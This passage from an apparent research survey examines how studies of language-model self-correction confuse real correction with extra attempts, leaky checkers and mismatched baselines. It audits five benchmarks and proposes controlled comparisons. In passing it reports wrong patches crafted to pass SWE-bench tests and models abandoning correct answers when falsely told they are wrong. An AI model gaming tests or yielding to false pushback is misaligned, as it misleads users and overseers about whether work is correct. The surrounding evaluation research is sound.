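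*GraphInstruct* (2026) attributes more of the benefit to telling the model only that it is wrong. When GPT-4o-mini generated graphs to meet written requirements, a pass-or-fail signal produced 75% of the total improvement over plain retries, and details of the failures produced the rest. But the plain retries had no checker. If the checker also ended the loop when a graph passed, some of that 75% came from keeping good graphs rather than from telling the model about bad ones.

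*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback with independent attempts, stopping both at the first success. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong added about one point on questions requiring reasoning from specialist material, but 17 to 26 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on programming tasks. A program can be written in many ways, so ruling one out should help little unless the model tends to repeat the same faulty program. The large gain also contrasts with the finding in *Falsification, Not Exposure* that small code models did no better than blind resampling even when given facts from running the program.

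Critiques made a much larger difference on the specialist questions. Independent sampling solved at most about 14% of the 28 tasks in five attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% with critiques. Feedback can also compensate for a weaker model. On a test of following complex instructions, the gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 33.3 points with five independent attempts to 6.7 points with the grader's detailed feedback.

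These results are good evidence that current models can use an explanation. However, critics given the grading rubric helped models fix far more of the failed requirements than critics without it. A critique based on the rubric can point out an error, but it can also reveal a requirement that the model might have met on its first attempt if it had known about it.

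## When is a correctness signal a fair part of the test?

Some users can check answers. A programmer can run a test suite, a mathematician can submit a proof to a proof checker such as Lean, and someone playing the Game of 24 can see whether an expression makes 24. None of them knows the answer in advance, so they have good reason to ask a model for it. Kamoi and colleagues count using the checker to guide the model's search as realistic. For these users it is a legitimate way to solve the task, and its success rate is worth knowing.

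Retries can raise accuracy substantially. According to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), the accuracy of AlphaCode, a competitive programming system, rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if one of AlphaCode's ten best programs was right. For someone who needs one working program, it doesn't matter that most of the others failed.

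But such a score measures the model and the checker together. Codex-S, for example, gained far less from extra samples without tests to select the correct one.

### Who has the checker?

A deployable checker uses only what a user has before anyone knows the answer. A scoring-only checker depends on the reference answer or on tests that the experimenters reserve for scoring. Unit tests can be either kind. In HumanEval, most problem descriptions include a few example tests, which a user who wrote the description would have. The descriptions don't include the tests that decide the score. A developer fixing a bug in an existing project has the project's current tests but not the ones that someone will later write to confirm the fix.

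The user must also be able to tolerate the failed attempts. A WebShop agent can buy the wrong foundation five times because the simulated shop resets after each trial, but a real customer would have to return five orders.

An experiment can fairly use a deployable checker to guide the attempts and a non-deployable one to decide the score. Gehring and colleagues, for example, gave models feedback from one set of tests and scored them on another.

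### Reflexion on HumanEval

Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own tests instead of using the scoring tests. For each HumanEval problem, GPT-4 wrote up to six tests, and Reflexion revised the program when it failed them. They reported 91.0% accuracy in Python, compared with 80.1% for a single program from GPT-4. They argued that earlier methods, including AlphaCode and Self-Debugging, were not eligible to report a first-attempt score because they relied on the scoring tests.

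The objection is reasonable. Reflexion's own score is fair in this respect, since a user could run the same procedure without an answer key. But Reflexion could write several programs per problem, whereas the baseline wrote one.

The method also depends on the quality of the model's tests. On MBPP's Python tasks, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1%. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Of the MBPP programs that failed these tests, 59% were correct.

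A smaller experiment used 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% with a single program and 68% with Reflexion. When it reflected without running tests, it solved 52%, because it had no signal for when to stop and broke programs that already worked. With tests but no written reflection, it stayed at 60%. This suggests that the reflections helped, but the 8-point gain is only four problems.

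Kapoor and colleagues later ran Reflexion and two other agents alongside some very simple baselines. The retry baseline asked GPT-4 for a new program, up to five times, until one passed the example tests in the problem description. The "warming" baseline did the same but raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5 along the way. The scoring tests then decided whether the final program was right. These are averages over five runs:

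| Method, all with GPT-4 | Accuracy | Cost for 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS, which searches a tree of programs | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| LDB, which debugs programs step by step | 93.3% | $6.36 |

The most accurate agent did no better than the warming baseline, which never shows the model a failed program. With GPT-4 from June 2023, Reflexion scored 80.2% and a single program scored 86.5%, so Reflexion's original 11-point advantage looks doubtful. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the baselines used the examples supplied with each problem while Reflexion wrote its own tests. The models are also old, and they left little room for improvement on HumanEval. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that reflection and debugging might help more on harder programming tasks.

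### When scoring tests become feedback

*Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* used the same tests for feedback and scoring. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote regular expressions, patterns that accept some strings of characters and reject others. For each of 30 tasks, software used the reference expression to produce 12 strings to accept and 12 to reject. After a failed turn, the model saw up to four of the strings it had got wrong. With four turns, it could see up to half of the 24 strings used to score it.

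These strings helped much more than a bare count of failed tests, and that comparison is still informative because both kinds of feedback came with the same turn limit and stopping rule. But a task counted as solved once the pattern handled 24 particular strings correctly, and such a pattern can still be wrong on other strings.

In a longer run of up to seven turns, the model passed all the tests on all 30 tasks. The experimenters then searched for new strings on which its patterns disagreed with the reference. They added 80 such strings to the tests, at most eight per task, so at least ten of the 30 patterns that had passed were wrong. After up to two more repairs, seven tasks still had errors. In one task, the pattern was supposed to accept only strings of seven or more letters, but the model's also accepted other characters before and after the letters.

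In real use, a user could provide a version of this feedback by listing some strings that the pattern should match and some that it should not. To measure how well that works, the experimenters would need to score the final pattern on different strings.

### How wrong answers get through

Most checkers accept some wrong answers. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. If it accepts every right answer, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

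p/(p + (1 - p)f).

With p = 0.20 and f = 0.05, 1,000 attempts produce 200 right answers and 800 wrong ones, and the checker accepts 40 of the wrong ones. So 200 of the 240 accepted answers, or 83%, are right. Retrying can't raise this share, because neither the chance of a right answer nor the chance of a wrong answer that passes changes from one attempt to the next.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the chance of ending with a right answer after a limited number of attempts. If s = p + (1 - p)f is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, then the chance of success within N attempts is

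(p/s) × (1 - (1 - s)^N).

For the same p and f, this gives:

| Attempts allowed | Checker accepts an answer | Accepted answer is right | Success with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 74.6% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 83.0% | 98.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 83.3% | 100% |

The checker's mistakes lower accuracy by 5 points after five attempts and by almost 16 points after 20. An experimenter who also used this checker for scoring would report 99.6% accuracy after 20 attempts and have no sign that 17% of the answers were wrong.

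The problem gets worse on harder tasks because there are more wrong answers for every right one. With an equally strict checker, 98.8% of accepted answers are right at p = 0.80, but only 29% are at p = 0.02. If the model can't solve the task at all, every accepted answer is wrong, and with enough retries the checker will almost certainly accept one.

### Weak tests and repeated attempts

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this effect with real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to accept or reject programs, then checked the accepted ones with much larger sets of tests. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited retries, many of these models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

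Accepted programs also became less reliable with each retry. In a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues treated 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. In this model, 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, but only 58% of those accepted on the second and 42% on the third, because mostly hard tasks remain by then.

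From the third attempt on, the tests let through more wrong programs than right ones. Whether to keep trying depends on how much harm a wrong program does. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if the attempts were free.

### Error rates measured since 2024

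Newer studies have found the same weakness in tests for larger programs. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues, each with tests for checking whether a patch fixes it. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an automated auditor wrote new tests for patches that had passed all the existing tests. A new test counted only if the patch failed it and the reference patch passed. The auditor overturned the passing result for 26.8% of the patches this way.

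*SWE-ABS* (2026) also strengthened the tests for this benchmark. Its new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041), according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem.

Stricter tests can instead reject valid patches. Of the 500 tasks, 53 had new tests that required some detail of the reference patch, so they could have rejected a different but valid fix. The experimenters revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. *SWE-ABS* reports 53 out of 500 as its false rejection rate, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this is the share of tasks with a problematic test, not the share of valid patches rejected.

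Rejecting correct answers does the most harm when a model has few attempts. Iyengar analysed an agent that solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified issues with one patch per issue. When a language model checked the patches and discarded those it rated as probably wrong, success fell to 25.1%, because some discarded patches were correct and the agent had no second attempt.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later successes are less trustworthy in mathematics. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions per problem, and software accepted those whose final answer matched the key. Mathematicians then reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, defined by how many attempts the first accepted solution took. They judged 28% wrong when it took one or two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight.

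The increase fits the theory, but many of these solutions probably had the right final answer but faulty reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at least 99% of the mathematical answers accepted by rule-based software are right. The software's more common error is rejecting right answers because of their format, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2".

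Language models that judge answers tend to be lenient. In Iyengar's analysis of 500 MATH problems, a judge picked at random from eight accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine judgements accepted 53% of the wrong ones, so adding judgements didn't help. On GPQA's science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine judgements raised success by up to 4.8 points.

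The value of f also depends on the model being checked, so a value measured with one model can't safely be applied to another. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak older model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. GPT-4o's accepted programs are still more reliable, because it writes far fewer wrong programs.

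Feedback may raise f further, because a model that sees which test failed can adjust its program to pass that test alone. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an attacker searched for wrong patches that would pass the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. An ordinary model doesn't search for such patches, so these figures show that wrong patches can pass but not how often they usually do.

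Proof checkers come closest to an ideal correctness signal. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows. But Gupta and Joshi note that Lean can't check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. When a model also translates the problem into formal language, it may produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### What each arrangement supports

A reported score supports a different claim depending on what guided or stopped the attempts.

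| What guides or stops the attempts | What the score shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | How accurate the model is after revising its answers | SCoRe |
| Tests the model wrote | How accurate the model is when it can run code but has no answer key | Reflexion on HumanEval |
| A checker users have, with separate scoring | How often the model and that checker together produce a right answer | The retry baseline with example tests |
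| A checker users have, which also decides the score | How often the checker accepts an answer | Proofs checked in Lean |
| The answer key or the scoring tests | How often at least one attempt matches the key or passes the tests | The regular expressions |

An acceptance rate can stand in for a success rate only when the checker almost never accepts wrong answers. When the feedback comes from the answer key, comparing two kinds of feedback can still show that a model uses the extra information, but the score doesn't predict what a user without the key would get. Whenever an outside checker stops the attempts, the model's score is evidence of correction only if it is higher than the score from blind resampling with the same checker, where the model tries again without seeing its earlier attempts or any feedback.

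## How sound are the published benchmarks of self-correction?

A benchmark's headline score usually doesn't show whether a model corrected its errors or just had more attempts. To find out, a reader needs to know who signals an error, who decides when to stop, which answer is scored, what the baseline is, and whether self-correction and the baseline get the same budget.

Five benchmarks from 2024 to 2026 differ on these points. *KOR-BENCH* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) covers reasoning from unfamiliar rules and includes a self-correction test. CorrectBench, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compares eleven correction methods. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct planted errors. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how models revise their answers with and without guidance. PostEDA-Bench, introduced in *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit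 Design* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tests agents on repairing and improving chip designs.

| Benchmark | Who signals the error? | Who ends the attempts? | Which answer counts? | What is the baseline? | Do budgets match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench | The answer key, almost certainly | The answer key, or a limit of five answers | The first right answer, if any | The model's first answer | No, up to five answers against one |
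| CorrectBench | The model, sometimes with search or other tools | Unclear | The last answer | A standard prompt and a step-by-step prompt | No, one to four calls per question |
| Self-Correction Bench | Nobody | The model | The only response | The same error in the user's message | Yes, one response each |
| RefineBench, unguided | Nobody | The model, within five turns | The latest answer | The model's first answer | No, up to five answers against one |
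| RefineBench, guided | A judge model with the scoring checklist | A limit of five turns | The latest answer | The first answer and unguided revision | Same turn limit as unguided revision, which often ends early |
| PostEDA-Bench, reflection test | Design-checking software | A successful check or an action limit, but unclear for the second attempt | The final design | One attempt without reflection | No, two attempts against one |

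### Several attempts against one

KOR-Bench has 1,250 questions about 125 rules, such as a new arithmetic operator or a modified cipher. Ma and colleagues invented or altered the rules so that a model could not recall the answers from training. In the self-correction test, models had up to four chances to correct each answer. They report that every model improved, by 10.36% on average.

They don't state outright that they used the answer key to choose which answers to send back, but two details make it almost certain. Every correction round opens with the message "Your answer is incorrect, please check your answer and provide a correct one", which would be false for a right answer. Each round's correction rate is also calculated as a share of the problems "still unresolved from the previous round". So a model almost certainly stopped working on a question once it answered correctly, which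 means its score could not fall.

The gain is modest for up to four extra attempts. The 16 models chosen for the paper's further analyses averaged about 44% in the main test. If the same models were used here and the 10.36% gain is in percentage points, up to four corrections fixed about 18% of their errors. Four fresh answers would fix as many if each had a 5% chance of success on the failed questions. The test didn't compare corrections with blind retries, so the whole gain could come from the extra attempts.

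The highest correction rate, 44.05% in the first round, was on multiple-choice questions about fictional worlds whose rules differ from real life. Telling a model that its answer is wrong rules out one option. In the main test, GPT-4o got 8% of these questions wrong, and more than half of its wrong answers would be true in real life. Once the real-life answer is ruled out, the one that fits the story is an obvious second choice.

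Ma and colleagues also found that later rounds added little, and describe two rounds as optimal. But the gains from blind retries would shrink in the same way, because the easier questions leave the pool first. The results support the narrower claim that these models score higher when someone with the answer key points out each wrong answer and allows more attempts.

PostEDA-Bench uses feedback that real users also have. Its 145 tasks come from the last stage of chip design, and an agent must either repair a layout that violates manufacturing rules or change a design to meet targets for speed, power or area. The agent can run the checking software itself, as an engineer would. An audit of 648 successful layout repairs found none that had changed the circuit's connections or devices, so passing the software's checks seems to be a good measure of success for layout repair.

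The baseline for reflection does not separate the value of the written lesson from the value of a second attempt, which can help even without a lesson. With reflection, Gemma-4-31B-it made two attempts, the second starting from the original design with only a written lesson from the first. Liu and colleagues compared this with one attempt under the same limit per attempt, and argued that any improvement "reflects genuine value from verbal reinforcement".

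The table compares their results with a single attempt allowed twice as many actions. Some of these scores come from adding up the reported gains. The last column shows what two independent blind attempts would achieve if all tasks in a group were equally hard.

| Tasks | One attempt | Two attempts with reflection | One attempt, twice the actions | Two blind attempts, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
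| Artificial rule violations | 82.0% | 91.0% | 95.0% | 96.8% |
| Violations left by design software | 28.0% | 44.7% | 43.3% | 48.2% |
| One design target | 64.6% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| Several design targets | 11.0% | 21.0% | 28.0% | 20.8% |

Blind attempts could therefore explain nearly all of the improvement. But they would probably score lower than the last column shows, because real tasks differ in difficulty and the model ran at temperature 0, where a second attempt may largely repeat the first. Reflection may well have helped, but measuring its effect requires a comparison with two attempts without a lesson, the kind of control that VRL-Bench includes.

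With the same total number of actions, a single long attempt did better than reflection on two groups of tasks and about as well on the others. The long attempt isn't a blind retry either, because the agent can keep building on a partly repaired design. The paper also says that a run ends on success, but not whether the agent still makes a second attempt after a successful first one. The data do show that two attempts with a lesson between them solve more tasks than one attempt of half the total length.

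### Correction methods against a plain prompt

CorrectBench compares self-correction methods on the same seven question sets, using about 100 questions from each. It includes RCI, Reflexion, three methods that rely on extra training, and methods that add a search engine or another tool. Its two baselines are a standard prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step.

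The table shows average accuracy across models. The paper's own averages for the correction methods mostly leave out Reflexion without tools, which had the lowest score on every set where it was tested. The last column covers all the methods that needed no extra training, including Reflexion without tools.

| Question set | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | Average of correction methods |
|---|---|---|---|
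| HotpotQA | 80.8% | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| GPQA | 18.6% | 16.5% | 29.6% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| AQuA | 61.2% | 60.2% | 65.6% |
| MATH | 75.1% | 72.6% | 78.0% |
| HumanEval | 72.7% | 60.1% | 73.8% |

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* concludes that the chain-of-thought baseline has competitive accuracy. This holds for the first two sets and GSM8K, but on the other four the baseline trails the correction methods by 5 to 14 points. It also scores lower than the standard prompt on five of the seven sets. The two baselines may not differ much in practice, because in the paper's example the standard prompt also led the model to work step by step.

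The largest average gain is on GPQA, where the first scores are suspiciously low. The standard prompt scored 18.6%, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. Some of the first answers may have been in a format that the scoring software couldn't read. A second pass could then raise the score by fixing the format, without any better reasoning.

The methods also used different amounts of compute. In a separate comparison on MATH, the standard prompt used one call and averaged 791 tokens, while the correction methods used one to four calls and 533 to 2,185 tokens. RARR, which checks an answer against search results, scored 76.3% with 533 tokens, compared with 69.5% for chain of thought with 1,804. But the baselines could not search, so the comparison is unfair by the standard of Kamoi and colleagues. The main results also include no blind resampling or self-consistency, so they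 can't show whether the extra calls were more useful for correction than for generating new answers.

It is unclear from the main text what ended the correction rounds. The formal description has K rounds and counts the last answer, which suggests a fixed number of rounds. But RCI averaged 1.2 calls per question and Reflexion without tools averaged 3.5, so the number evidently varied between questions. The stopping rule matters because the original experiments with both methods used the answer key to decide when to stop.

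A separate experiment is more informative because it measured both the fix rate and the break rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed wrong and right answers with RARR and with CoVe, a method in which the model checks its answer by asking itself questions about it. The paper concludes that both methods corrected errors effectively with few misjudgements. Combining the rates with Claude's first scores gives these changes in accuracy:

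| Question set | First score | CoVe: fix rate / break rate | CoVe: change | RARR: fix rate / break rate | RARR: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% / 8.1% | +18.8 points | 30.7% / 5.5% | +19.0 points |
| AQuA | 81.3% | 36.0% / 8.0% | +0.2 points | 49.3% / 4.3% | +5.7 points |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% / 6.7% | +0.2 points | 51.3% / 4.5% | +2.0 points |

CoVe would hardly change Claude's accuracy on AQuA and HotpotQA, even though the share of wrong answers it fixes is at least four times the share of right answers it breaks. These are rough estimates, because the reviewed answers came from several models and Claude might treat its own answers differently. If many of the answers came from weaker models, Claude could have fixed them by ignoring the original answers and solving the questions itself.

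CorrectBench's strength is that it tests many methods on the same questions. Its data support the claim that some of these methods, given more computation and sometimes a search engine, score higher than a single answer to a standard prompt.

### Testing correction without the answer key

In Self-Correction Bench, Tsui used the correct answers only for scoring and gave models just one response. Each question comes with a planted error, which is either in the model's own unfinished response, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, in the same words. In one example, the model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when it was in the model's own response.

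The benchmark measures this difference as a "blind spot":

1 - (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Fourteen openly available models without special training in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%. A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. A model with rates of 8% and 2.8% would have the same blind spot, so the measure doesn't show how often a model corrects errors.

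The experimenter planted the errors, and both versions allow one response at temperature 0, so neither the selection of unlucky failures nor extra attempts can explain the difference.

However, in the user-message version, a model could ignore the mistaken answer and solve the question from scratch without finding the error. Some of the blind spot may therefore reflect the difference between starting a new answer and continuing an old one. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

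Planted errors may also differ from a model's own. One of the three datasets uses 448 real mistakes from model-written solutions, but the tested model would not necessarily make the same ones. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That experiment also has the selection problem, because it began with failures, so some of the corrections could be due to luck on the second attempt.

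Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models can often correct such errors if something prompts them to continue. But every question contains an error, so doubt is always appropriate, and the benchmark can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. It therefore can't show whether adding the word would raise accuracy in ordinary use. The main result supports the claim that these models often leave a given error uncorrected in their own response, even though they can reach the right answer when the same error comes from a user.

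RefineBench tests more directly whether models can improve their own answers. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including questions from the California bar exam and essay questions from South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements. GPT-4.1 judges the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement.

In the unguided test, models received no feedback and could stop revising at any turn, up to a limit of five. The latest answer counted, even if an earlier one was better. Pass rates changed by anything from a 2.5-point loss to a 2.6-point gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3%, and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%.

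Of the five benchmarks, this is the best measure of what a user would gain from unaided revision, because it counts right answers that the model changes to wrong ones. It has no fresh-answer baseline, but this matters less because the measured gains are small. The strict pass rule may hide some progress, since a model that fixes three of four missing requirements gets no credit. Results also varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law, or about 11 of roughly 140 problems. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

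### When the checklist becomes the feedback

In RefineBench's guided test, models are told which requirements they missed. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 81.7% after one revision and to 98.4% after four. Without guidance, it reached only 20.8% after one revision. The model had the same number of attempts in both one-revision results, so the large difference between them must come from the feedback.

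That feedback both points out an omission and tells the model what the judge wants. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues gave two models the complete checklist without saying which requirements their answers had missed. The pass rates were:

| Model | First answer | Unguided, fifth turn | Full checklist, fifth turn | Missed requirements, fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
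| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

The full checklist alone produced around 70% of the guided gain for both models. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can revise their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. Another explanation is that the first prompt left out some of the requirements, as in Self-Refine's writing task. Giving models the checklist before their first answer would help distinguish these explanations. The checklist may also reveal parts of the solution, because for most problems language models wrote it with access to the reference answer. The solution-based feedback in *Feedback Friction* raises the same concern.

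The guided score also uses the same checklist to give feedback and to measure success. Experts with doctorates judged 96.1% of 854 sampled requirements appropriate, so most of the checklist seems sound. But this doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 applies the checklist correctly, and a model that revises after each rejection has several chances to have a wrong answer accepted. The 98.4% is therefore the share of answers that GPT-4.1 accepts after up to four targeted revisions, which may be higher than the share that are correct.

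Lee and colleagues came closer to an independent measure by giving models feedback on only half of each checklist and scoring the other half separately. The models handled the requirements in the feedback well but still struggled with those held back. This supports the claim that models can follow specific requests for changes, but it provides little evidence that such requests help them find other faults in the same answer.

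## Which baselines and metrics separate correction from search?

KOR-Bench, CorrectBench, RefineBench and PostEDA-Bench allow extra attempts but don't compare correction with blind retries at the same budget. A researcher can make this comparison by having a model continue from the same first answers under conditions that differ in what the model is told about its mistakes.

### Five ways to continue from one first answer

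The model answers every task once, and the researcher marks and stores the answers. Every condition starts from these stored answers, as in the experiments by Verma and by Bai and colleagues. Three of the conditions apply only to wrong answers: blind resampling, placebo feedback and diagnostic feedback. The other two are:

- False alarm: after a right answer, the model sees that answer and the placebo's notice that it is wrong.
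- Unaided revision: the model reviews all its answers, right and wrong, and decides for itself when to stop.

Blind resampling, placebo feedback and diagnostic feedback all allow the same maximum number of attempts, and each stops at the first answer that matches the answer key.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Blind resampling and the first answers | The gain from extra draws when the key picks out the successes |
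| Placebo feedback and blind resampling | The effect of seeing the failed answer and knowing that it failed |
| Diagnostic feedback and placebo feedback | The value of the information about the error |
| False alarm and the first answers | How readily the model gives up right answers when told they are wrong |
| Unaided revision and the first answers | What a user without the key gains or loses |

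Some methods also change the first prompt, so they can't start from stored answers. *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026) splits the gain from such methods into the change from a plain answer to the method's first-round answer and the change from there to the final answer. Only the second change can come from revision.

An experiment needs both the placebo and blind resampling, because they can lead to different conclusions. *Falsification, Not Exposure* tested small code models on 290 model-task pairs where eight earlier programs had all failed. One condition showed the model a failed program with facts from running it. The placebo kept the program, the template and the number of bullet points, but replaced the facts with generic text. The models solved 26 cases with the facts and 11 with the placebo, so the facts helped. But they also solved 26 with blind resampling, and only 8 when they saw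 the failed program alone. The facts seem to have offset the harm from seeing the failed program, although prompt length may also have contributed.

The messages should also have the same role (the label for their source, such as the user, a tool or the model itself) in every condition. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) showed models the same wrong claim, word for word, either within their own reasoning or in a message with an outside role. The outside role raised the share of cases in which models explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 settings. The effect on final answers was much weaker, because models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. If the placebo appeared as the model's own text and the diagnosis as a tool's output, the role could account for much of the difference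 between their results.

The false alarm, which tells a model that its correct answers are wrong, works best alongside a control that tells it they are right. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers when told they were wrong, but only 2% to 3% when told they were right. Most of the loss therefore came from the false feedback rather than from reconsidering the answer.

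This condition also needs many initially right answers to give a precise estimate. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?", but this was 4 out of 20, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

A model could pass the false-alarm test by ignoring all feedback. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore measures both how often a model drops a right answer when a user objects without giving new information and how often it corrects a wrong answer when it receives relevant evidence. Likewise, a low loss under false alarms is a good result only if the model also responds to diagnostic feedback.

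### What to count

The basic measures are the fix rate, the break rate and the net change in accuracy without the answer key. Each rate needs a stated denominator. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports both fixes and breaks as shares of all answers, while Reitich divides fixes by the wrong answers and breaks by the right ones. If a model has 600 right answers out of 1,000 and breaks 90, its break rate is 9% by the first method and 15% by the second. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) lists the denominator of every rate it uses and calls a rate without one ambiguous.

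The rates at which a corrector fixes wrong answers and breaks right ones need a baseline, because any second run will do some of both. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for software that briefly takes over when a robot-control model stalls. On a simulated hammering task, the model succeeded in 54.0% of 972 episodes on its own, and the software raised this by 13.5 points. The software rescued 63.5% of the failures and spoiled 29.1% of the successes, compared with 43.2% and 36.8% for a plain re-run.

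The extra rescues account for 9.4 of the 13.5 points, and the smaller number of spoiled successes accounts for the other 4.1. On three other tasks, the software rescued between 21.5% and 40.7% of failures, but plain re-runs rescued about as many. On the hammering task, a simple script that moved the arm back to an earlier position did about as well as the trained corrector.

False gains can also come from first answers that the scoring software can't read. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated these cases from those in which both the first and revised answers were readable. Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but only 0.7 points came from questions with two readable answers. Tencent's much larger Hy3 gained 27.5 points, none of them from such questions.

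They then had models state a readable answer from the reasoning already written. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the change on questions with two readable answers. Some of the remaining gap may be real, since a second pass can finish a calculation that a length limit cut off.

When a model gets several retries, the researcher should also record the conditional success rate, the chance that an attempt succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a small model passed 40.1% of programming tasks on its first attempt. Its next four attempts, all repairs, solved 5.3%, 2.0%, 0.4% and 0% of the tasks still unsolved before each attempt.

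*The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) treats this kind of decline as a reason to clear the conversation and start again at a calculated point, while keeping the total at six attempts. But success rates also fall because the tasks still unsolved are harder. A more useful measure is therefore the excess of the conditional success rate with feedback over the rate for blind resampling at the same attempt.

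### A worked example with 1,000 tasks

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 tasks right at first. Each condition then allows one more answer per task, and the results are:

| Condition | Fixed | Broken | Right at the end | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling, with the key | 100 | 0 | 700 | +10 points |
| Placebo feedback, with the key | 110 | 0 | 710 | +11 points |
| Diagnostic feedback, with the key | 140 | 0 | 740 | +14 points |
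| Unaided revision | 100 | 90 | 610 | +1 point |

A paper that reported only diagnostic feedback would show a gain of 14 points. Blind resampling produces 10 of them, so feedback adds 4. Seeing the failed answer with a notice that it is wrong contributes 1 of those 4 points, and the diagnosis contributes the other 3.

Without the answer key, revision raises accuracy by 1 percentage point. If the model instead answered all 1,000 tasks again from scratch with the same settings, it would fix about 100 wrong answers and break about 100 right ones, leaving accuracy unchanged. Revision without the key fixes no more answers than that but breaks 10 fewer, which accounts for the gain.

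The false alarm helps to predict results with an imperfect checker. Suppose the model abandons 25% of its right answers when told they are wrong, and a user has a checker that catches 80% of wrong answers but also rejects 10% of right ones. If the checker sends only the bare notice, the model will fix about 88 of the 320 wrong answers it catches and break 15 of the 60 right answers it rejects. The gain is then 7.3 points, compared with 11 for a perfect checker. (This assumes that the errors the checker catches are no easier or harder to fix than the others.)

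A second retry is harder to compare because the two conditions no longer face the same mix of tasks. Suppose half of the 400 failures are easier tasks, on which a blind retry succeeds 40% of the time and a retry with diagnostic feedback 60%. On the harder half, both succeed 10% of the time. The first retry then fixes 100 tasks without feedback and 140 with it, as in the table. The second retry fixes 66 tasks in both conditions. Feedback still helps on the easier tasks, but only 80 of them remain in that condition, compared with 120 in the blind one.

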